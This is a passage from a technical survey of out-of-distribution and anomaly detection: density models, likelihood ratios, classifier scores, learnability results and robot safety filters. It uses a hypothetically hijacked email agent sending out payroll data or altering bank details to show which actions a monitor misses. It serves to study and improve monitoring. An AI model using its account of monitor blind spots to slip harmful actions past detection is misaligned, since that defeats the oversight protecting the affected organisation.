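Le Lan and Dinh accept that few designers would choose coordinates that defeat their own detector, but point out that camera sensors, image processing and resizing all set coordinates without anyone thinking about anomalies. A more serious limit is that their proof covers only continuous data. If there are finitely many possible cases, each has its own probability, which relabeling cannot change. The score also failed on DNA fragments, which are strings written in a four-letter alphabet, so coordinates can't be the whole explanation. Discrete data do involve comparable choices, such as how software divides a text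 into units and whether two sentences with the same meaning count as one case or two.

### Is the model wrong, or the idea?

Researchers have offered several explanations for the house numbers, and it helps to put them in one equation. Let p be the distribution of the reference data and q the distribution of some other source. The average log density that p gives to cases from q is

average of log p(x) over q = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

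where H(q) is the entropy of q and the KL divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how much q differs from p. For cases from p itself, the average is −H(p). So cases from q will look more normal than the reference data, on average, whenever

H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p)

Samples from a source very different from the reference data can still have a higher average density under the reference distribution than the reference data does, if the source's entropy is low enough. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives the simplest example, in which the reference distribution p is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the source q is a much narrower Gaussian with the same mean. If q has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average log density under p is 0.495 nats per coordinate higher for samples from q than for samples from p, or 495 nats higher in 1,000 dimensions.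 Zhang and Wischik regard this as basic probability, not a paradox.

The house-number images in SVHN seem to fit the pattern. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same means as CIFAR-10's but smaller variances (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three color channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1). They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Their analysis is approximate and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but it correctly predicted that fading images toward gray, which shrinks the variance, would raise their density.

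Serrà and colleagues explain the result by complexity, which they measure as each image's size in bits after lossless compression. Across a dozen image collections, the correlation between compressed size and log density was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. When they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until only a single color was left, the density rose as the images got simpler. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, suggest that this happens because models like Glow learn how neighboring pixels relate to each other, and these relations are not specific to the training images. A plain wall behind a house number presumably fits them very well.

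Low-dimensional structure can have the same effect. Suppose one case in 10⁵⁰ comes from a source with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates, compared with 1 for the ordinary data. Being ten times narrower in 100 coordinates multiplies the source's peak density by 10¹⁰⁰. Even after allowing for its rarity, the source is 10⁵⁰ times as dense at its peak as the ordinary data, although no one would ever see a sample from it. Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues made this argument in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024).

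*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that a perfect model would not fail, whereas all the accounts above allow that it might. The paper argues that sampling from the true source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, however long it went on. The true density of a house number is then zero, KL(q‖p) is infinite, and a perfect model would detect every house number. On this view, the high densities that Glow assigns to house numbers are errors.

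Tiny errors in a model's probabilities can make it rate abnormal cases as more likely than normal ones. Suppose there are a million normal cases, all equally likely, and 10,000 abnormal ones that never occur. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability onto the abnormal cases gives each of them a probability of 1 in a million and each normal case slightly less, so it rates every abnormal case as more likely than every normal one. Yet the usual test of such a model, its average log probability on new normal cases, falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256. With 100 abnormal cases, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough, and the average would fall only to −13.8156.

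These explanations are hard to test against each other because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Glow never generates house numbers, but both explanations predict that. Other evidence favors the explanation that the model is in error. If Glow were accurate, its internal representation of CIFAR-10 would lie in a shell of radius √3,072 ≈ 55.4, but Choi and colleagues found average radii between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and a collection of celebrity faces. So the model was inaccurate even about the kind of data it had trained on. Zhang and colleagues also showed that one can train a model to give low densities to chosen unfamiliar images while keeping a good score on familiar ones, so ordinary training evidently leaves the densities of unfamiliar images undetermined.

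Their case that a perfect model would succeed is weaker. It assumes that the two sources never overlap, which they admit is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make every density positive. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) argues that clothing and digits must have reasonably separate distributions because people tell them apart easily. But the two Gaussians above overlap everywhere, and in 1,000 dimensions anyone could still tell their samples apart, since one set lies about 31.6 from the center and the other about 3.2. The example also weakens Zhang and colleagues' objection that overlap makes perfect detection impossible, because the unavoidable error may be far too small to matter.

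The problem has not reliably faded as image generators have improved, as it should have if crude models were the only cause. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that a better generative model is not consistently a better detector, and that diffusion transformers, a more recent kind of generator, can fail badly. This does not refute the error explanation, because the error could be as small as in the example with a million cases. But it means that a designer can't use the quality of a model's images, or its score on ordinary data, as evidence that its densities are safe to use.

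### The repairs

If high densities can be as suspicious as low ones, an obvious repair is to flag both. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M cases and computes

s = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from data that they had held back. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches when each contained two images, and all of them when each contained ten. That is a large improvement, but a monitor often has to judge a single action, and ten consecutive actions of an email agent rarely all come from the same unfamiliar source.

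The test also fails when an unfamiliar source has the same average density as the reference data. When the researchers trained Glow on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, and the photographs were even slightly closer to the training average. CIFAR-100, which has more kinds of objects, was nearly as hard to detect with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the difference between typical and dense regions, but proposes another test. This test transforms the training data into something like white noise and flags any input that does not look like white noise after the same transformation.

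Choi and colleagues tried to correct for errors in the model. They trained five models separately and scored each case by

average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

across the five, treating low values as suspicious. The idea is that separately trained models will disagree about unfamiliar cases. To their own surprise, this detected house numbers better than a test of distance from the typical shell. Later results were less encouraging. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the performance, and Ren and colleagues obtained an AUROC of just 0.221 when they used the method to tell digits from clothing.

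The most successful family of repairs compares two models. Ren and colleagues use

s(x) = log q(x) − log p(x)

where p is the model of the reference data and q is a "background" model with the same design. They train q on copies of the data in which they have changed letters or pixels at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. This destroys the distinctive patterns but keeps general features such as the share of G and C, so the subtraction cancels much of what the two models have in common. The AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing.

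For bacteria, the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. At the threshold that catches 80% of the new bacteria, the method would also flag 47% of the familiar ones. The researchers also chose settings for q using bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so they had tuned the detector on the same kind of novelty they tested it on.

Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using a file compressor. Their score is

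s(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size of the image. A simple image has a high density but also a small L(x), so it no longer looks normal merely because it is simple. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950, and for single-color images from 0.024 to 1.000. For CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.582 to only 0.736. Even that is flattering, because new CIFAR-10 photographs, which a perfect detector should not distinguish from the training photographs at all, had an AUROC of 0.618.

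Kamkari and colleagues instead add a measure of local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data can vary near a point. They treat a case as normal only if both its density and its local dimension are high. High density with low dimension suggests a thin region like the one in the earlier example, where density is very high but samples almost never occur. This fix is aimed at simple, highly constrained inputs, and would not help with an unfamiliar source whose density and dimension both match those of the reference data.

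A repair can also break what was already working. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores, using a model trained on pictures of clothing. The paper promotes a rival method, so one should read its figures for the competition with some care, but the pattern is striking:

| Unfamiliar images | Density alone (AUROC) | Likelihood ratio (AUROC) | Complexity correction (AUROC) |
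|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Density alone detected noise, scenes and house numbers well here. Correcting for complexity fixed the failure on digits but reduced detection of noise to chance, and the likelihood ratio reduced detection of house numbers nearly to chance.

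### What a likelihood ratio assumes

This trade-off is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for practically any score computed from a single case, there are other distributions against which it does no better than chance. One of their examples starts with a two-dimensional Gaussian centered at zero and flips the sign of the second coordinate of every sample in the upper left or lower right quadrant. Every sample now lies in the upper right or lower left, so half the plane is empty, but each one is exactly as far from the center as before and has the same density under the original Gaussian. Even with a perfect model, a density score and the typicality test both have an AUROC of 0.5 against the altered distribution. The product of the two coordinates would easily separate the two distributions, but only someone who expected that kind of change would think of using it as a score.

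The typical set also relies on an assumption of this sort. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet that sequence is not in the typical set, whose members have about 750 heads. Zhang and colleagues point out that one could replace a sequence of 750 heads in the set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be just as small and slightly more probable, so smallness and high probability cannot be the reason to treat all heads as abnormal. Most people would still be suspicious of 1,000 heads in a row, probably because they can imagine a two-headed coin. They are then comparing two distributions, and the sequence is about 10¹²⁵ times as probable under the two-headed coin as under the 75% coin.

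If p describes normal cases and q describes anomalies, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the ratio q(x)/p(x) gives the highest possible detection rate at every false alarm rate. The ratio also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the designer must know q to compute the ratio.

Zhang and Wischik show that many of the repairs are likelihood ratios with different guesses for q, the distribution of anomalies. Ren and colleagues guess that anomalies resemble corrupted copies of the reference data. Serrà and colleagues in effect use q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), which makes an anomaly more probable the better it compresses. Others have used large collections of miscellaneous photographs to represent q. Some scores taken from a classifier's output can also be written as likelihood ratios.

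The plain density score is a likelihood ratio too. If q is constant, then q(x)/p(x) is high exactly where p(x) is low, so a designer who fits a density model and flags low values is assuming, usually without noticing, that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space. This is why the choice between megabytes and logarithms mattered. File sizes spread evenly in megabytes are mostly large, while file sizes spread evenly in logarithms include many tiny ones.

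Suppose the finance office's email agent has a one-in-a-million probability, based on its log, of taking each of three actions: answering a customer in Swahili, sending the payroll file to an outside address, and quietly changing the bank details on a supplier's record. A density score flags all three. The designer then adds a distribution q for a hijacked agent, which gives the payroll action a probability of 1 in 100 and leaves the other two at one in a million. The ratio of q to the original probability is 10,000 for the payroll action and 1 for the Swahili reply, so the detector no longer flags the harmless reply. But the ratio is also 1 for the changed bank details, because the designer did not think of that fraud, and the detector misses an attack that the density score would have caught.

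## Whether unusual inputs are the ones that cause errors

A popular alternative to modeling density is to reuse a classifier that the designer has already trained for some other job. Suppose the finance office has one that sorts incoming mail into invoices, statements and complaints. For each message x, the classifier computes one number per class, the logit f_c(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

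p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating an input as suspicious when the highest of these probabilities is low. As an anomaly score, this is

s(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x)

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing that detection doesn't necessarily need a density model.

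The maximum softmax probability measures how strongly a classifier favors one class over the others, not how well any class fits the input. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The maximum probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits got even higher probabilities.

### Energy, distance and neighbors

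Suppose an ordinary invoice gets logits of 12, 2 and 2, and a bizarre message gets 6, −4 and −4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both messages get a maximum probability of 0.9999. The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

s(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The invoice scores about −12 and the bizarre message about −6, so the message now looks more anomalous. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. A photograph got a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number got 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

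Liu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of new CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested it on six collections of unfamiliar images. On average, the softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy score 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for two of the six collections. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs. But the usual training loss, like softmax, depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of an input's logits would change its energy without changing the loss. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether energy tracks anything useful.

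Fine-tuning the classifier to give high energies to a large, miscellaneous set of web images cut the share of anomalies wrongly accepted to 3.3%. But this again requires guessing what anomalies look like, as every likelihood ratio does. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests these methods on plant diseases, likewise uses a validation set of unfamiliar images to choose its target energies.

Two other scores use the classifier's features, the vector z(x) that it computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, find the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. They then compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

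s(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

This distance is measured in standard deviations and then squared. A feature vector 3 units from the mean adds 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but 36 where it is 0.5. Up to constants, the score is the negative log density of a Gaussian fitted to the nearest class, so the method again relies on density, now over features that the classifier learned. In distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, it achieved an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for softmax. Slightly altering each image and combining several layers of the network raised the AUROC to 0.991.

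Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether the features of each class really follow a Gaussian distribution, and found that they do not. Their score needs no such assumption. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example:

s(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

A high score means that the input has few close neighbors in the training data. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and compared the four scores on one classifier, again with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs:

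| Score | House numbers wrongly accepted | Textures wrongly accepted | Scenes wrongly accepted | Average over five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 55.2% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 23.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 28.0% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

Nearest neighbors did best on average, but the ranking depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar image. Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four on house numbers and by far the worst on scenes.

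### Rejecting errors instead of strangers

All these figures measure how well a score separates one collection of images from another, but a monitor on a surgical robot or a self-driving car is meant to stop wrong predictions before they do damage. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors as two tasks, and their results show that a score can be much better at one than the other. They trained one model to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. Its softmax score picked out the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.96, but separated blog posts from newspaper text with an AUROC of only 0.61. For a classifier of film reviews, the score was better at detecting reviews from other sources (0.94) than mistakes (0.82).

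Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that only the first task matters for safety. Let f(x) be the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

*Out-of-model-scope* detection means flagging inputs outside D_f, the set of inputs that model f handles correctly. A second model trained on the same data will make different mistakes and so have a different scope, but the same inputs will count as out-of-distribution (OOD). "Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" argues that researchers adopted OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection because they believed that a model is right on inputs like its training data and wrong on all others.

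Models get some unfamiliar inputs right, so unusual inputs do not always cause errors. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. It is not obvious at what brightness the photographs become out-of-distribution. Whatever threshold a designer chooses, a monitor that rejects every photograph above it will reject many correct answers.

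Models also get some familiar inputs wrong. The same classifier misclassified 6.3% of the ordinary photographs. This mismatch is more dangerous because a good OOD detector will not flag those inputs.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and using two network designs. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, were altered versions of familiar images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), or contained small changes designed to fool the network. With new kinds of objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most scenarios. It missed more with altered images and those designed to fool the network, and it flagged many images that the model had classified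 correctly.

The brightness figures show where such results come from. Given 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10,000 brightened by a factor of 3, the classifier would get 630 of the ordinary ones and 4,480 of the brightened ones wrong. A perfect OOD detector would flag only the brightened photographs. It would catch 88% of the errors, but the classifier would be right about 55% of the flagged photographs.

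Half of those photographs are unfamiliar, which is rarely true of inputs in ordinary use. Suppose that only 100 images in 10,000 show new kinds of objects, all of which the classifier must get wrong, and that it misreads 6.3% of the other 9,900. It then makes about 724 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of them, or 14%, and misses the other 86%. The 7% figure therefore understates the share of errors that OOD detection misses where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

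Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis distance, and found that the rankings changed with the test. Outside-the-Box, which encloses the training features in boxes and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way when scored on unfamiliar images. Someone choosing a monitor from published OOD results could easily miss the one that catches the most errors.

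They advise fitting the monitor only to training images that the classifier gets right, which resembles the advice about contaminated logs. One of their classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe input. With such images removed, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and the proportion of false alarms barely rose.

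Their case is convincing for classifiers, where researchers have correct labels and can count the errors. It is harder to apply to the email agent, because Ω would have to give the right action for every message. An error is also not the same as a danger. If a fraudster sends an invoice with altered bank details and the mail classifier labels it "invoice", the label is correct and the message is within the model's scope, even though the message is dangerous.

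### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues object instead that classifier-based scores are not even good at finding unfamiliar inputs. Softmax and energy scores indicate whether the model's choice among familiar labels is uncertain, while Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbor scores indicate whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and the answers can differ, as they did when the classifier mistook dogs for something familiar.

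One study tested uncertainty scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of these photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. The scores barely distinguished such photographs from images of unfamiliar objects, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Models were also often confident about images they had no label for. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, the scores wrongly accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 models.

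Li and colleagues estimated the best result that feature-based scores could achieve by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real designer would not have the unfamiliar images. Even this "oracle" fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar images, using features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining difficulty. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

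The usual remedies run into the same difficulty:

- **Ensembles.** Training several models and measuring their disagreement captures uncertainty that comes from having too little data. With unlimited familiar data the disagreement would vanish, though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** The researchers trained a model to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines and keyboards more than they resemble cups.
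- **Outlier exposure.** Training the model to be unsure about a large set of miscellaneous images improved detection on most of their benchmarks. It also cut the model's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

The last result supports Guérin and colleagues, since a model that learns to be unsure about strange images classifies fewer of them correctly. Li and colleagues advise designers to decide whether they want a system that copes with blurred photographs or one that rejects them. But some of the failures they report would not concern Guérin and colleagues. For example, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted, based on its uncertainty scores, over 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. If the model judged most of those pairs correctly, accepting them was the correct behavior for a safety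 monitor.

### When detection cannot be learned

A designer might hope that a cleverer algorithm would settle the matter. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what any algorithm could achieve if it saw only familiar examples. They call detection *learnable* if, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration,

average error after n examples − lowest achievable error ≤ ε(n)

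where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. "Lowest achievable" means the lowest error of any detector in the family that the algorithm chooses from, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Errors include accepting unfamiliar inputs, flagging familiar ones and giving a familiar input the wrong label.

If the familiar and unfamiliar messages can come from any pair of sources, detection is provably not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. This is because both sources may sometimes produce the same message. The best detector accepts that message when unfamiliar messages are rare and flags it when they are common. The training data contain only familiar messages, so they are the same in both cases, and the algorithm will produce the same detector for both and be wrong in one of them.

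Put formally, let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Learnability requires that, for every α,

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

A detector can avoid flagging any familiar input by accepting everything, or avoid accepting any unfamiliar input by flagging everything. The equation holds only if a single detector can do both at once, or come arbitrarily close, which is generally impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

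Even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the family of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension, in learning theory), can flag any given input, and includes a detector that accepts infinitely many inputs. For the standard neural networks in the paper, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images of a given size is finite, but for CIFAR-10's size it is about 10⁷³⁹⁸. An algorithm could succeed by flagging every image it had never seen, once its training data included nearly every image likely to occur.

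The theorems don't rule out success under narrower assumptions. If unfamiliar inputs always stay at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, and the space of inputs is bounded and closed, a nearest-neighbor detector approaches the lowest achievable error, provided the familiar classes are learnable. This is consistent with the good results for telling house numbers from photographs. But a designer can't check the distance assumption in advance, and it may hold for images but fail for the features a classifier computes from them. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, but their features overlapped almost entirely in Li and colleagues' classifier.

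Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends the theory to the measures researchers usually report and again proves several impossibility results. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice and that the theory is too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one bound on the amount of data covers every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive when only non-uniform learnability is required. This improves the theory, but a designer who doesn't know which case applies may not know how much data is enough.

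### Whether the test results still apply

Safety engineers have a reason to want OOD detection even if it is a poor way to find errors. Suppose the finance office's mail classifier gets 1% of typed invoices wrong and 20% of photographed ones. In testing, 5% of invoices were photographs, so the overall error rate was 1.95%, and the firm judged that acceptable. Then several suppliers start sending photographs of invoices from their phones, and the share of photographs rises to 50%. The error rate is now 10.5%, although the classifier has not changed.

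A monitor that flags photographed invoices would be a bad error detector, since 80% of its alarms would be for invoices the classifier got right. But the rise in alarms would show that the 1.95% figure no longer applied, even if nobody knew which invoices the classifier had misread. Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates on conditions those data covered poorly.

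This also answers part of Guérin and colleagues' argument. If their preferred monitor catches 95% of errors in testing, that figure is also a test result and could fall when suppliers change their habits. They come close to the engineers' position when they suggest one could call a set of inputs out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. They note that this definition would apply to the whole set and not to any single input, and they set it aside as a different problem from the one most OOD research addresses.

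Hodge and colleagues call the conditions that engineers have specified for a system its *operational design domain*. A self-driving car might leave this domain when the rain is heavier than its designers allowed for. Inside the domain, it can still meet a traffic sign that was too rare in the training data, or one that the model failed to learn despite seeing it in training. Hodge and colleagues count all three cases as out-of-distribution, so their use of the term includes some of the errors that Guérin and colleagues worry about.

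The right response differs too. After an alarm, the car might hand control to a person or switch to a slower, safer mode. A gradual change in the inputs might instead call for collecting new data, retraining the model and revising the safety case. Dietterich suggests that organizations also count anomalies and near misses to find evidence of new kinds of failure before anyone is hurt.

Hodge and colleagues criticize researchers who treat "in-distribution" as a synonym for "safe". They note that a change in the data can be an improvement, for example if a medical system starts to see more patients from a minority group. They also warn that a detector that is right 99% of the time does not make a system safe, because the remaining 1% can be enough to cause serious accidents. Dietterich's example of an acceptable risk for freeway driving is one death in 100 million hours. Hodge and colleagues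 add that engineers have to trace how a missed input affects the whole vehicle, whereas most OOD research considers only the model.

They also describe a "feature gap", in which two things differ greatly in meaning but have a similar shape or texture, so a detector that relies on learned features can't separate them. This weakens the engineers' reply to the critics. A rise in alarms is good evidence that conditions have changed, but the absence of a rise is poor evidence that they haven't, and Dietterich accepts that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. The firm using the mail classifier would still need to check a random sample of invoices by hand occasionally.

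The reply also assumes that somebody has written down the intended conditions. The finance office could do this for its email agent by listing the languages, suppliers and tasks it has tested. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain except in narrow applications, so the company that makes the agent's underlying language model has no such list to check new conditions against.

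## Keeping a system's actions close to its training data

Detecting an unfamiliar situation doesn't determine how the system should respond. Some roboticists decide this in advance by turning the definition of unsafe behavior into a constraint, so that the robot may act only where it has data. Many robots plan by searching for the actions with the best outcomes predicted by a learned model, and this search favors actions whose results the model overestimates. These errors are most likely where the model had few training examples, so an unconstrained search tends to lead the robot into unfamiliar situations.

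### Planning to stay near the data

The simplest constraint permits an action only if its density in the training data is at least some minimum. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, point out that a robot can obey this rule at every step and still reach a state where every action breaks it. Suppose the minimum is 0.05 and the robot can turn left or right. Turning left has a density of 0.3 but leads to a corridor where no action has a density above 0.001. Turning right has a density of 0.1, and the robot can then continue with actions of density 0.1 forever. The rule permits both turns, but a robot that turns left will soon have no permitted action.

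A Lyapunov density model scores an action by the least familiar moment that must follow it, assuming that the robot does its best to stay on familiar ground:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ]

Here s is the robot's state, a is its action and P is the density of that state-action pair in the training data. Turning left scores −log 0.001 ≈ 6.9 and turning right scores −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3. The upper limit is −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0, so the robot may only turn right. If G is accurate, any action within the limit leads to a state with another action within the limit, so the robot never has to leave the region its training data covers.

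To compute G, the researchers start with −log P(s, a). They then repeatedly replace each value with the larger of −log P(s, a) and the lowest G available in the next state. Each round extends the lookahead by one step, and in the example a single round gives the left turn the corridor's value of 6.9. An ordinary density limit with a longer planning horizon would not be enough, because for any horizon the researchers can construct a case where the trap lies just beyond it.

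In separate simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient whose blood glucose the controller had to keep near a target, the method each time earned more reward than a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement between several models, or no limit. The results depended heavily on the threshold. With a loose threshold the hopper fell over, and with a moderate one it hopped to its target. With a strict one it stayed close to the data by standing still, so it never reached the target.

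The researchers could not directly measure whether a run had left the training data, so they counted failures such as falls. The experiments therefore show that the constraint is useful, but the researchers assumed the link between unfamiliarity and danger. The method also depends on the designer's choice of coordinates, because density does.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy built the controller in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* for robots that predict the results of their actions from camera images. Such predictions can be badly wrong outside the training data. In one demonstration, the prediction model's training data had no examples of a car entering a forbidden zone. When the researchers had the model predict the result of driving in, it showed the car jumping to a safe place outside.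 A controller that relied on this prediction would treat the zone as harmless.

To remedy this, the researchers train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the networks disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network itself predicts. They count disagreement above a threshold as a failure, just like a predicted failure, and set the threshold by a conformal method on held-out runs. The controller then calculates how close the robot would come to failure from each state even if it took the best actions to avoid it. If a proposed action would bring the robot too close, the controller substitutes a safer one.

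In a test with the simulated car, the training data was 1,000 safe runs that never entered the forbidden zone. The filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognized to 43%. This was an easy test for the definition because the researchers had made the unfamiliar region the dangerous one.

A harder test required a simulated arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The researchers ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

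| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Training a filter only on successful runs comes closest to defining unsafe behavior as unusual behavior. This filter did better than no filter, but its failure rate was 28%, compared with 20% for the filter that also used real failures. The second filter also intervened almost three times as often, which may explain some of the difference. Treating ordinary randomness as a danger as well prevented a few more failures but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

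Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 runs in which a real robot arm had toppled a Jenga tower. Fewer of these replays ended in collapse with their filter than with one that covered only known failures. The researchers do not guarantee zero failures, and they warn that the model can also be wrong about familiar situations.

### Which surprises are dangerous?

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use successful runs to detect failures rather than prevent them. Their robots learn tasks by imitating people. Their best anomaly score comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce a noise vector that is too long, so the score is the vector's squared length. The threshold for flagging a failure changes during the task, because a robot reaching for a towel receives different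 observations from one folding it. A conformal method limits the chance that a successful run will ever cross the threshold.

Researchers tested failure detectors on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They also changed the conditions, for example by raising the camera 10 centimeters during a run or by giving a green towel to a robot trained on white and gray ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector for each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A designer who had to choose one detector in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

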